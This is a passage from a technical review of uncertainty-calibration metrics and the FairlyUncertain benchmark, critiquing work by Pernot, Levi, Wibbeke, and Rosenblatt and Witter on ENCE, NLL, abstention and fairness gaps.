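For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the stated 95th percentile, the procedure relabels that point as the 80th percentile. In tests on eight small data sets, it lowered the calibration error of a neural network on all eight. For a linear model, it lowered the error on six and raised it slightly on two.

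Levi and colleagues object that this procedure can make estimates appear calibrated even if σ has nothing to do with the errors. The observed shares can't fall as p rises, so a curve R that fits them always exists. To show this, they generated 50,000 cases with a true σ between 0.1 and 1, trained a network to predict the outcomes, and gave each case a random σ between 1 and 10. After recalibration, the calibration curve was almost perfectly straight, but the reliability diagram showed that the stated and actual spreads were unrelated. They got the same result with an object detector whose uncertainty output they had left untrained.

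Kuleshov and colleagues had already written that forecasts must be sharp, meaning narrow, as well as calibrated. They measure sharpness by the average stated variance, which answers part of the objection because random widths raise that average. With σ drawn evenly between 1 and 10, the average variance after recalibration should be about 3.7 times the mean squared error. A correct σ would make the two equal, so comparing them, which is the simplest check in the table, would have revealed the fault.

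Sharpness doesn't distinguish a constant σ from the correct one by this definition, though. In the table, both have an average variance of 5.84, because any σ whose average variance matches the mean squared error has the same sharpness. Averaging σ instead of σ² would give 2.42 for the constant σ and 2.2 for the correct one. Even then, sharpness has no target value, and Pernot argues that this may make it useless for validating a single model, as opposed to choosing between two.

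Levi and colleagues dispute the measure of calibration more than the recalibration method, and they acknowledge that isotonic regression works well despite the flawed definition behind it. Their own method multiplies every σ by one factor, chosen to minimize NLL. They compared the two methods on a detector that predicts the position and size of objects in street scenes. ENCE for the detector's four outputs started between 13% and 25%. Their method reduced it to 5–8% and isotonic regression to 4–13%, with each method better on two outputs.

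They are right that a straight calibration curve is weak evidence that σ is correct. The curve averages over the whole test set, so it can't show whether cases with a high σ have larger errors. ENCE can show this, unless σ is the same for every case. When a model reports only μ and σ, the curve also depends on an assumed distribution, so it can bend even if every σ is correct, as it does for Pernot's data set E. Pernot found it hard to tell from the curve alone whether a model's σ values were uninformative or twice as large as they should be.

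### When the predictions are biased

Because squared errors include any error in μ, a biased prediction can make a correct σ look too small. If σ = 3 is correct but every prediction is 4 points too low, the mean squared z-score is (9 + 16)/9 ≈ 2.8.

Using the variance of the z-scores instead of their mean square removes a bias that all cases share and gives the correct value of 1 here. It doesn't help if half the predictions are 4 points too low and the other half 4 points too high, because the z-scores then average zero and their variance is again 2.8.

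Pernot prefers the mean square because developers often intend σ to cover the model's own errors, and he recommends testing for bias separately, both overall and within bins. He did this for the network predictions of molecular atomization energies described earlier. The average z-score was close to zero overall. When he sorted the molecules by σ and split them into 100 bins, the average was compatible with zero in 97% of the bins. That share fell to 88% when he sorted by molecular mass and to 80% by the fraction of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen). Some of the apparent error in σ for particular kinds of molecule may therefore be error in μ.

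Small ensembles distort the test in a different way. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of only n predictions, σ is a noisy estimate, and values close to zero produce very large z-scores. For normal errors, Pernot gives the correct target for the variance of z as (n − 1)/(n − 3) instead of 1. That is 2 for an ensemble of five and about 1.07 for an ensemble of thirty. A well-calibrated five-member ensemble would therefore look badly overconfident against the usual target.

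### The number of bins

A perfectly calibrated model doesn't get an ENCE of zero on a finite test set. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, shows that its ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. With M cases in N equal bins and normal errors, the RMSE in each bin has a relative standard error of about √(N/(2M)), and taking absolute values turns this noise into an average gap of roughly

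√(N / (πM)).

For 5,000 cases this is 2.5% with 10 bins, 5% with 36 bins and 8% with 100 bins.

As with ECE, this noise matters most for well-calibrated models. If every σ is 25% too large, the number of bins has little effect on ENCE. But if ENCE falls from 30% to 5% after recalibration, the correction may have removed five-sixths of the error, or all of it if the remaining 5% is noise.

To correct for this, Pernot computes ENCE for several numbers of bins, N, plots it against √N and extends the fitted line back to N = 0. The intercept estimates the miscalibration without the noise, and its confidence interval should include zero if the model is calibrated. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises leaving out very small numbers of bins, where the points often depart from the line, and keeping at least 30 cases in each bin. For the molecule data,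 ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins, but the intercept was 2%, still significantly above zero. For two collections of materials data that other researchers had recalibrated, the intercepts were 6% and 7%.

An analyst who only wants to rank methods on one data set can use the same bins for all of them. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which compares methods on optical pulse signals, does this with 15 bins.

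Another approach is to compute a 95% confidence interval for each bin's mean squared z-score and count how many intervals contain 1. About 95% should if the model is calibrated. In the molecule data, 86% did when Pernot sorted the cases by σ, but only 60% did when he sorted by molecular mass and 62% by the share of heteroatoms. For many light molecules the mean squared z-score was around 0.5, so σ was about 1.4 times too large. Unlike ENCE, this method has a fixed target, but it needs many bins with at least 100 cases each, and Pernot reserves it for test sets of more than 10,000 cases. The smallest regression data set in FairlyUncertain has 747 cases in total.

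Ties in σ cause a further problem. The 13,885 molecules have only 138 different values of σ, apparently because isotonic regression produces a step function. Equal-sized bins then split groups of molecules that share a σ, and the order of the file determines which bin each molecule goes into. Pernot suggests shuffling the data repeatedly to see how much the results change, or merging small groups of ties without splitting any. Neither choice changed the conclusions in this case.

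### Heavy tails

Every measure based on squares depends heavily on extreme values, which are common in practice. In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) tested nine published sets of predictions in chemistry and materials science, all already recalibrated. He tested each set first by comparing RMSE with RMV, then with the mean squared z-score. Both tests follow from the same assumption about how errors relate to σ, yet five of the nine sets passed one and failed the other.

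For the molecule data, the mean squared z-score was 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.01, so the network passed that test. But its RMSE was 26% larger than its RMV, with an interval from 0.1% to 68%, so it failed the other test. Such a wide interval from nearly 14,000 cases indicates that a few of them determine the result.

A case with a very large σ strongly affects the mean variance, but its z-score is small, so it hardly affects the mean squared z-score. When Pernot removed the 5% of cases with the largest σ, the two tests agreed notably better on three of the five data sets where they had disagreed. In the other two, the errors themselves had heavy tails, which can distort both tests.

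The confidence intervals also become unreliable. Pernot simulated calibrated data sets of 5,000 cases and computed 95% intervals by bootstrapping. When σ² had a very heavy tail, the comparison of RMSE with RMV accepted fewer than 80% of the data sets instead of 95%, while the mean squared z-score still accepted 95%. When the errors had heavy tails relative to σ, both tests accepted too few data sets, only about 65% in the most extreme simulation.

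The opposite mistake also occurs. In one of 33 further data sets on materials, five extreme errors raised the mean squared z-score to about 820, but they also made its confidence interval so wide that the data set passed. The two tests agreed on only 14 of these 33 data sets, although σ had been recalibrated by minimizing NLL, which should bring the mean squared z-score close to 1.

Sorting cases into bins by σ separates the large σ values from the small ones, but each bin can still contain extreme errors, so ENCE and UCE have the same weakness. So do recalibration methods that adjust σ until one of these statistics reaches its target.

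Pernot recommends the mean squared z-score as the more reliable of the two average tests, after a check for heavy tails. The check uses a measure of skewness based on the gap between the mean and the median, which runs from −1 to 1. He advises caution if it exceeds 0.6 for σ², or 0.8 for the squared errors or squared z-scores. If the tails are too heavy, he sees three options:

- Add the cases with the largest errors and uncertainties to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the tails shrink.
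- Give up formal tests and judge calibration from plots.
- Report prediction intervals or whole distributions instead of σ.

He considers the last option the most promising, but it tests the coverage of intervals, whereas the calibration axiom concerns the variance. An interval with the right coverage implies the right variance only if the shape of the distribution is known, so a model can have excellent intervals without showing that it satisfies the axiom.

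### A benchmark of the measures

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures, including RMSE, sharpness and the pinball loss, which scores predicted quantiles. They trained an ensemble of five neural networks on each of 16 real data sets, with 164 to 34,941 cases, and 10 synthetic ones, with 1,000 cases each. They then used each measure to rank the data sets from best to worst calibrated, and compared the rankings to see which measures agreed.

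On the real data, the metrics formed two clusters, and those within each cluster gave similar rankings. The first contained RMSE, sharpness, NLL, CRPS, the interval score and the pinball loss. The second contained the calibration curve's error score, the quantile calibration error and the average gap in interval coverage, with ENCE fitting less closely. Correlations between the clusters ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative. For one data set, the model was highly reliable by the metrics in the first cluster but the worst of all by those in the second.

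Wibbeke and colleagues treat this as evidence of serious inconsistency, and say the metrics in the first cluster agree because they are proper scoring rules that use no bins. A simpler explanation is that these metrics all rise with the size of the errors. RMSE doesn't involve σ, and sharpness doesn't involve the outcomes. As with NLL in classification, the level of a proper score isn't suited to comparing calibration across data sets. The two clusters disagree because they measure different things, so the disagreement isn't evidence that either measures them badly.

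The next experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself before and after recalibration. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods, including isotonic regression and the single-factor method, to the models for the real data sets. They counted a change in a measure only if it exceeded 3%. For nearly every combination of method and data set, at least one measure improved while another got worse. They warn that researchers could make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing which measure to report.

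The two-bin example shows how this can happen without any noise. If a developer replaces the σ values of 1 and 4 with a single value of 2.42, ENCE falls from 0.20 to a perfect 0, while NLL rises by 8% and CRPS by about 4%. NLL and CRPS are the better guide here, because the change discards all the model's information about which cases are hard to predict.

#### A test with a known answer

To find out which measures to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated forecasts whose σ was correct by construction. They took the outcomes from the real data sets, assigned a σ to each case, and drew the prediction from a normal distribution around the outcome with that σ. Then they spoiled the forecasts in four ways:

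- They multiplied every σ by 0.9.
- They multiplied the σ values by factors ranging from 0.9 to 1.1.
- They multiplied every prediction by 0.9.
- They multiplied the predictions by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the σ values by factors from 1.1 down to 0.9.

A measure succeeded if its value worsened by at least 3%. Most measures in the second cluster detected the uniform change in σ, but several of them gave better scores when the factors varied. The proper scores mostly failed to detect the uniform change in σ, and only NLL reliably detected the scaled predictions. In 100 repetitions of the fourth test, the most reliable measures were ENCE, UCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which combines the coverage and width of intervals. Detection was least reliable on the two smallest data sets, with 164 and 206 cases. Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that calibration measures need at least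 500 to 1,000 cases, and they recommend ENCE for general use.

### How far the benchmark supports ENCE

The 3% rule favors measures that start near zero. For normal errors, multiplying a correct σ by 0.9 raises ENCE from the noise level to about 0.11, a huge relative change. It raises the expected CRPS by only 0.3% and the expected NLL by 0.012, because most of either score comes from the unpredictability of the outcomes. Both scores change in the right direction, and comparing them case by case could detect this with enough data, but the changes usually can't reach 3%.

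Some of the proper scores' apparent mistakes may have been correct ratings. The simulation adds the noise to the predictions, so multiplying them by 0.9 also shrinks the noise. For an outcome of 10 and σ = 5, this lowers the mean squared error from 25 to 0.81 × 25 + 0.01 × 100 = 21.25. The "spoiled" predictions are closer to the outcome on average, so a score that rates them as better is right, although σ no longer matches the errors.

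The fourth test, on which ENCE did so well, changes μ and σ together. Wibbeke and colleagues want a measure that responds to both, since they define calibration as accurate predictions combined with correct uncertainty. Responding to both is a drawback under the calibration axiom, because a measure can succeed on the test by reacting to errors in μ, which the axiom doesn't restrict.

ENCE also behaved oddly on the synthetic data, where it had weak to moderate negative correlations with most other measures. With only ten data sets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these correlations may mean little. They could also arise because ENCE measures error relative to the stated uncertainty. The synthetic outcomes contain no noise, so the true σ is zero everywhere, and both errors and stated uncertainties can be tiny. A model with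 an RMSE of 0.001 and σ = 0.002 has an ENCE of 0.5, while one with an RMSE of 1 and σ = 1.1 has an ENCE of 0.09. The first model has a worse ENCE even though it is better on every absolute measure. ENCE is undefined for a model that correctly states σ = 0, because the formula would divide by zero.

Pernot's warnings are harder to dismiss. Wibbeke and colleagues praise ENCE for having no hyperparameters, but they had to choose the number of bins. They used 10 and found no substantial change with 7 or 15. This is reassuring for comparisons on one data set, but the noise in ENCE also depends on the number of cases. They held out 30% of each data set for testing, which is about 49 cases for the smallest and 10,500 for the largest. With 10 equal-sized bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ENCE of about 25% on the smallest and less than 2% on the largest, so a ranking of data sets by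 ENCE partly reflects their size.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about heavy tails, because Wibbeke and colleagues removed outliers from all the data sets before training, and the errors in the controlled test were normal by design. Their results support using ENCE to detect a mismatch between σ and the errors when there are enough cases and few extreme ones. ENCE could still be unreliable on the data sets that Pernot examined. Wibbeke and colleagues also cite an earlier study, with four measures and four synthetic data sets, that favored Kuleshov's calibration score.

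#### The coverage width-based criterion

CWC was the most stable measure in the controlled test. If W is the average width of the intervals divided by the range of the outcomes, and C is their coverage, then for 95% intervals

CWC = W × (1 + e^(50 × (0.95 − C))) if C is below 0.95, and CWC = W otherwise.

CWC is so sensitive because its penalty is steep. If the errors are normal, multiplying a correct σ by 0.9 lowers coverage from 95% to about 92.2%, which raises CWC about 4.5-fold. Multiplying σ by 1.1 raises CWC by only 10%.

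Wibbeke and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to choose the penalty factor, here 50, and that the measure checks only one level of coverage, so errors in different groups can cancel. The formula has two other faults that they don't list as drawbacks. The score doubles when coverage drops just below 95%, and a perfectly calibrated model has coverage below 95% in about half of all test sets. Also, if a model predicts σ = 0 for everyone, its intervals have no width, so CWC is 0, the best possible score, however large the errors are.

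## How existing methods score on the two axioms

FairlyUncertain compares eight ways of producing σ, four for yes-or-no outcomes and four for numerical ones. Rosenblatt and Witter built all eight on XGBoost with its default settings, except where a test varied one. The methods that learn σ by minimizing NLL did well on both axioms, with one exception on the largest data set. The methods that measure disagreement within an ensemble were badly calibrated, and two were also inconsistent.

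### Yes-or-no outcomes

Three of the methods for yes-or-no outcomes train k models on bootstrap samples and predict whatever most of them predict. They differ in how they measure uncertainty:

- The plain ensemble reports the standard deviation of the k predictions.
- The selective ensemble reports the p-value from a test of whether the models are equally likely to answer yes or no.
- The self-consistency ensemble reports 2k₀k₁ / (k(k − 1)), where k₀ models answer no and k₁ answer yes. This is the share of pairs of models that disagree.

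The fourth method, Binomial NLL, trains a model to output a probability p and reports σ = √(p(1 − p)). XGBoost classifiers minimize NLL by default, so the method uses the probabilities that an ordinary classifier already provides.

The table gives each method's NLL on the five data sets and the range of its consistency scores when tree depth varies. Lower is better for both.

| Method | ACS | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | German | Consistency |
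|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Selective ensemble | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.40–0.45 |
| Self-consistency ensemble | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.21–0.26 |
| Binomial NLL | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Same σ for everyone | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.56 | Near 0 |

The last row, which isn't part of the benchmark, shows the NLL of a rule that gives every prediction the same chance of being wrong, equal to the error rate of an ordinary XGBoost model on that data set. (For ACS, a set of US census data, the error rate comes from the task of predicting income.) All three ensembles do worse than this rule on every data set, even though the rule uses no information about who is hard to predict. Binomial NLL beats the rule on all five, but only narrowly on COMPAS.

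The ensembles score worse than a constant because they are overconfident. The ordinary model is wrong about 32% of the defendants in COMPAS, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.46 if everyone is equally hard to predict. The plain ensemble's NLL of 1.8 is equivalent to predicting a σ of about 0.06 for everyone. Binomial NLL has the acknowledged advantage of minimizing NLL in training, but that doesn't explain why the ensembles score worse than a constant.

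Binomial NLL also does best on the grouped test, which doesn't use NLL. When people were grouped by stated uncertainty, the spread of errors in each group followed Binomial NLL's σ most closely. The spread also rose with the plain ensemble's σ, but had no visible relationship to the estimates of the selective and self-consistency ensembles. This test partly depends on consistency, because erratic estimates make the grouping erratic, which shrinks the differences between groups.

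### What the votes measure

The consistency scores partly reflect the formulas that turn votes into uncertainty. With ten models, the three formulas give:

| Votes | Standard deviation | Share of pairs that disagree | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 6–4 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 7–3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 8–2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 9–1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

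If two models change their answers and a vote goes from 5–5 to 7–3, the standard deviation falls only from 0.50 to 0.46, but the p-value drops from 1 to 0.34. If the vote is 5–5 at some tree depths and 9–1 at others, the p-value varies over almost its whole range. The selective ensemble's consistency scores of 0.40 to 0.45 are close to the worst possible, since numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5.

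The selective ensemble scores worse partly because its scale is wider. Relative to the largest value each method can output, the selective and self-consistency ensembles are about equally inconsistent, and Binomial NLL is still clearly better than both.

Black and colleagues use the p-value to decide whether a majority is large enough to trust as the answer most models from the same learning pipeline would give, not to estimate the variability of outcomes. They prove that when the p-value is at or below a chosen level α, such as 0.05, the probability that the ensemble returns a different answer from the one most models would give is at most α. With ten models, a p-value of 0.05 or less requires a vote of at least 9–1. The guarantee holds whether or not the majority is correct.

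The p-value also depends on how many models the developer trains. If 70% of the models agree, the p-value is 0.34 with ten models but below 0.0001 with a hundred. Training more models makes the majority's answer more certain but doesn't make the applicant's behavior more predictable.

The standard deviation of the votes is steadier than the p-value near an even split, but less steady near a unanimous vote, where one dissenting vote in ten raises it from 0 to 0.30. In a test set of hundreds or thousands of people, this jump would probably occur between depths for some of them. But the plain ensemble's highest score is 0.09, so the benchmark probably uses the standard deviation of the models' probabilities rather than their votes. This would also explain the overconfidence, because if ten models give an applicant repayment probabilities between 0.53 and 0.57, the standard deviation is at most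 about 0.02, even though repayment is nearly a coin toss.

### Numerical outcomes

For numerical outcomes, the benchmark compares a plain ensemble with three methods that learn μ and σ. The first, Normal NLL, minimizes the NLL of a normal distribution. Rosenblatt and Witter print its loss as

−log σ + ½ ((x − μ)/σ)²,

where x is the outcome. The logarithm has the wrong sign. As printed, both terms fall as σ grows, so the loss has no minimum and a model trained on it would make σ as large as possible. The reported results are reasonable and nearly identical to those of the other two learned methods, so this is probably a misprint and not a mistake in the code.

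The other two methods address a weakness of NLL in training neural networks. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that each case's influence on μ is proportional to (y − μ)/σ². If a network fits some cases badly early on, it raises their σ to match the errors. This reduces their influence on μ, so further training does little to improve their fit. In one experiment on data that followed a simple wave with very little noise, a network trained on NLL still hadn't fitted the wave after ten million updates, while one trained on squared error took about 100,000.

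Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β) but treats this factor as a constant when adjusting σ. The update to μ is then proportional to (y − μ)/σ^(2−2β), which matches ordinary NLL at β = 0 and squared error at β = 1. Rosenblatt and Witter use the recommended β = 0.5, which divides each error by σ instead of σ².

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, object that Seitzer and colleagues never checked whether β-NLL's variances are calibrated. In their method, called Faithful NLL in the benchmark, the network learns μ from squared error and σ from NLL, and training σ can't change any part of the network that μ uses. They prove that adding σ this way leaves the predictions as accurate as those of a network that predicts only μ.

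The table gives NLL first and the consistency score second.

| Data set | Cases | Plain ensemble | Normal NLL | β-NLL | Faithful NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP (infants' test scores) | 747 | 3.9; 0.02 | −0.60; 0.08 | −0.60; 0.06 | −0.58; 0.08 |
| Insurance (medical costs) | 1,338 | 21; 0.03 | −0.67; 0.09 | −0.65; 0.06 | −0.64; 0.07 |
| Communities (violent crime) | 1,994 | 120; 0.05 | 0.35; 0.12 | 0.34; 0.11 | 0.34; 0.12 |
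| Law School (grades) | 22,342 | 200; 0.05 | −0.25; 0.11 | −0.25; 0.08 | −0.25; 0.09 |
| Twins (prenatal visits) | 68,995 | 160; 0.09 | 0.41; 0.20 | 0.41; 3.26 | 0.41; 0.19 |

The plain ensemble is the most consistent method on all five data sets and by far the worst calibrated. The three learned methods have almost the same NLL. They also have similar consistency scores, except on Twins, where β-NLL is an outlier.

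XGBoost may explain why the learned methods perform so similarly. It gives each leaf of a tree the value

−Σg / (Σh + λ),

where g and h are the first and second derivatives of each case's loss and λ is a penalty on large values. For μ under NLL, g = (μ − y)/σ² and h = 1/σ². If σ is the same throughout a leaf and λ is small, the σ² cancels and the leaf's value is simply the average error, as it would be under squared error. The extra factor in β-NLL cancels too. Dividing by the second derivative is in fact one of the two changes that Stirn and colleagues propose for neural networks. σ can still affect where a tree splits the data, but the main fault that the two alternatives correct is much weaker in XGBoost. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how they compare in neural networks.

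### Why the ensembles are overconfident

An NLL of 200 on Law School means the average squared z-score is about 400, so the errors are roughly 20 times as large as the predicted σ. A few students with a σ close to zero could account for some of this, but the ensemble would be overconfident even without them, because its σ shrinks as data accumulate.

Suppose each model predicts a student's grade by averaging the grades of n similar students in its training data. The averages from different samples then have a standard deviation of about σ/√n, as in the simple case that George and colleagues worked out. With 400 similar students, the spread among the models is one-twentieth of σ, the same ratio as in the Law School result.

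The results fit this explanation. The ensemble's NLL is lowest on IHDP, the smallest data set, and far higher on the three largest. The models disagree less when they have more data. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should shrink in this way, but a measure of how much outcomes vary should not.

The ensemble's consistency is also largely due to its small estimates. Multiplying its Law School estimates by 20 to match the errors would worsen its consistency score from 0.05 to about 1, compared with 0.11 for Normal NLL. The same adjustment would put it behind Normal NLL on Communities and Twins. If a benchmark scored consistency relative to the size of the errors, the ensemble could go from the most consistent method on these data sets to the least consistent, apart from β-NLL's erratic result on Twins.

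These results are evidence against using disagreement to measure outcome variability, but not against ensembles in general. The benchmark doesn't test the deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, which average the models' predicted variances and add the disagreement between the models to that average. For yes-or-no outcomes, a developer could similarly average the models' probabilities and compute σ from the average.

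### Abstaining on uncertain cases

Rosenblatt and Witter next let the classifiers abstain on the people with the highest uncertainty estimates. They measured the error rate among the remaining people and several gaps between two demographic groups. The main gap was statistical parity, the difference in the share of each group that gets a positive prediction. For each method, they excluded up to a quarter of the people, choosing the number that minimized a combination of the error rate and two fairness measures.

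The table compares an ordinary model, a model that abstains using Binomial NLL, and a threshold optimizer, which is a fairness method that sets a different cut-off for each group.

| Data set and method | People decided | Error rate | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income, ordinary model | 100% | 22.0% | 18.1 points |
| ACS Income, Binomial NLL | 83% | 17.6% | 19.4 points |
| ACS Income, threshold optimizer | 100% | 23.3% | 2.9 points |
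| COMPAS, ordinary model | 100% | 31.6% | 19.4 points |
| COMPAS, Binomial NLL | 89% | 29.2% | 20.6 points |
| COMPAS, threshold optimizer | 100% | 34.4% | 4.2 points |

The other results follow the same pattern. Rosenblatt and Witter tested four uncertainty methods on six prediction tasks, and abstaining lowered the error rate in all 24 combinations. The statistical parity gap was smaller than the ordinary model's in 12 combinations and larger in the other 12, usually by less than the standard deviation between runs. A control that abstained on people at random did about as well on parity. Its 17.4-point gap on ACS Income was smaller than any of the four methods' gaps.

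An invented example shows how abstaining can reduce errors without reducing the gap. Each group has 100 applicants, with repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.55 or 0.1:

| Group | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1 | Approved | Approved after abstaining on 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 75% |
| Second | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 50% |

Abstaining on the applicants with a probability of 0.55 lowers the error rate from 17% to 10%, because nearly half of those predictions were wrong. But the gap in approvals grows from 20 to 25 points, because the remaining applicants differ most clearly between the groups. With other numbers, the gap could shrink.

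### The disagreement with Cooper and colleagues

Rosenblatt and Witter call their result surprising because it seems to contradict a main claim of Cooper and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues trained ensembles that abstain when their members disagree, and reported that most fairness benchmarks were "close-to-fair" without any method designed to improve fairness.

The two papers measure fairness differently. Cooper and colleagues compare groups by their rates of false positives (wrongly predicting yes) and false negatives (wrongly predicting no). A model can have equal error rates and still give one group more positive predictions, especially if outcomes differ between the groups. Unequal positive predictions therefore don't refute the claim.

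Equalized odds, another measure in the benchmark, is more relevant because it compares error rates. Rosenblatt and Witter write that abstaining often improves it, but they also call the effect unreliable. The second description fits their results better, since the gap shrank in only 10 of the 24 combinations. On COMPAS it grew with all four methods, from 18.8 points to between 19.9 and 21.9. The benchmark still doesn't test the claim directly, because it compares men and women on COMPAS, whereas Cooper and colleagues compare white and non-white defendants.

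The results that Cooper and colleagues highlight don't show that abstaining reliably closes gaps either. They tested a simple ensemble and a "super" ensemble, whose members are themselves ensembles and so disagree less. Both abstain unless about 85% of the members agree.

| Data set and gap | Average single model | Simple ensemble | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positives by race | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
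| Adult, false negatives by sex | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| New York mortgages, false negatives by ethnicity | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many individual models on COMPAS and the mortgage data, the gaps were already small before any abstention. They conclude that studies reporting large gaps often relied on a handful of models whose error rates happened to differ. FairlyUncertain does not contradict that conclusion. Cooper and colleagues have stronger evidence for it than for the claim that abstaining makes predictions fairer.

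Their results do show that disagreement among models helps predict errors. On Adult, the simple ensemble's predictions would have been wrong for almost 40% of the people on whom it abstained, compared with 8% of everyone else. Abstaining with the selective ensemble also lowered the error rate on all six tasks, so there must be some relationship between vote-based uncertainty and actual spread, even though the grouped test found no visible one.

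Abstention rates can also differ between groups. On Adult, the simple ensemble abstained on 28% of men and 11% of women. Cooper and colleagues argue that uneven abstention is better than giving one group more inaccurate and arbitrary predictions, and say they rarely observed uneven abstention. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that under-represented groups are more likely to receive uncertain predictions, so abstaining sends them to unaided human decision-makers while others get faster and more consistent decisions. Abstaining also discards information, since even an uncertain prediction can help a person decide.

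### Whether reporting σ makes regression fairer

For numerical outcomes, Rosenblatt and Witter claim that good uncertainty estimates improve fairness without any explicit fairness method. Ordinary statistical parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. The gap is the largest difference, over all values, between the shares of each group with a prediction at or below that value. Rosenblatt and Witter propose uncertainty-aware statistical parity, which replaces each prediction with a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then compares the distributions of these draws.

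The idea behind this is reasonable because outcomes scatter around their predictions, so two groups' actual grades can overlap a lot even if their predicted grades hardly do. On the Law School dataset, the gap between the racial groups was 0.484 for actual grades but 0.965 for an ordinary model's predictions.

| Data set | Actual outcomes | Ordinary model | Plain ensemble | Normal NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
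| Communities | 0.561 | 0.644 | 0.620 | 0.370 |
| IHDP | 0.153 | 0.144 | 0.101 | 0.048 |
| Insurance | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| Law School | 0.484 | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.196 |
| Twins | 0.161 | 0.404 | 0.389 | 0.096 |

But adding noise makes groups overlap whether or not the noise is correct. Suppose a model predicts 70 for everyone in one group and 75 for everyone in the other. The gap is 1 if σ = 0, 0.38 if σ = 5 and 0.20 if σ = 10. A developer could bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero by overstating σ. The plain ensemble, whose uncertainty estimates are far too small, barely reduces the gap on Law School.

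The target for this measure should therefore be the gap between the groups' actual outcomes, which is 0.484 on Law School, instead of 0. If μ, σ and the normal shape were all correct, the random draws would have the same distribution as the actual outcomes in each group, and so the same gap. Normal NLL's gap of 0.196 is well below 0.484, so the model makes the groups look much more alike than they are. If grades in both groups were normal with equal spread, gaps of 0.484 and 0.196 would correspond to group averages 1.3 and 0.5 standard deviations apart. The model must have understated the difference between the groups, overstated σ or assumed the wrong shape.

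Adding σ moved the gap between groups closer to the actual gap on Law School and Twins, but further from it on Communities, IHDP and Insurance. The IHDP and Insurance data sets may be too small to tell whether adding σ helped. If the benchmark held out a fifth of the cases and the groups were equal in size, two identical groups would differ by about 0.14 on IHDP and 0.11 on Insurance by chance, which is close to the actual gaps.

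The comparison with dedicated fairness methods is also uneven. On Law School, these methods reduced the gap to around 0.9, but they report no σ, so Rosenblatt and Witter scored them without added noise. Giving their predictions the same σ would have reduced their gaps too.

Reporting σ doesn't change what happens to anyone if decisions still depend only on μ. A school that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades would admit the same people as before. The results support using σ to describe how much the groups overlap, but they don't show that reporting it makes predictions fairer.

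### Later work

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of these experiments and no later study that scores methods on both axioms. Rosenblatt and Witter's package would be a starting point for one, though its PyPI page gives only a one-line summary and no instructions.

In the closest later study, *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) address a related question. They cite the benchmark's finding that gaps remain after abstention but don't retest it. They trained 900 pipelines on German employment records to predict long-term unemployment and compared the uncertainty for four groups defined by gender and nationality. Each model returned a set of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, and a larger set indicated more uncertainty.

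Choices in building the pipelines affected the size of these sets and how often they contained the true outcome for particular groups. Pipelines with smaller sets didn't necessarily have the right coverage for every group. Broden and colleagues varied many choices together and measured group averages, whereas the consistency axiom concerns one setting at a time and each person's σ. Their results support the concern that a developer's choices can change the reported uncertainty, but they don't show which of the benchmark's methods is most consistent.

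## What the two axioms leave out

Some uninformative estimates of σ pass the practical tests of both axioms. Even the true σ does not describe the shape of the outcome's distribution or the errors in the model's predictions.

### Sharpness

The constant σ in the earlier two-group example was wrong for everyone, yet it was perfectly consistent and met two of the three calibration conditions. The benchmark's grouped test doesn't detect such an estimate either, because sorting people by a constant σ produces arbitrary groups, and the errors in each group have a spread of about σ.

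Weather forecasters had already met this problem. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose choosing the sharpest forecast, meaning the one with the most concentrated distributions, among those that are calibrated. They simulated 10,000 days. Each day has a state μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal around μ with a standard deviation of 1. Four forecasters predict it:

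- The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and states the long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and σ = √2.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes in a second bell curve, centered one unit above or below it at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after a meteorologist, picks one of three flawed forecasts at random. One is too high, one is too low and one is too wide.

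| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 90% intervals | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
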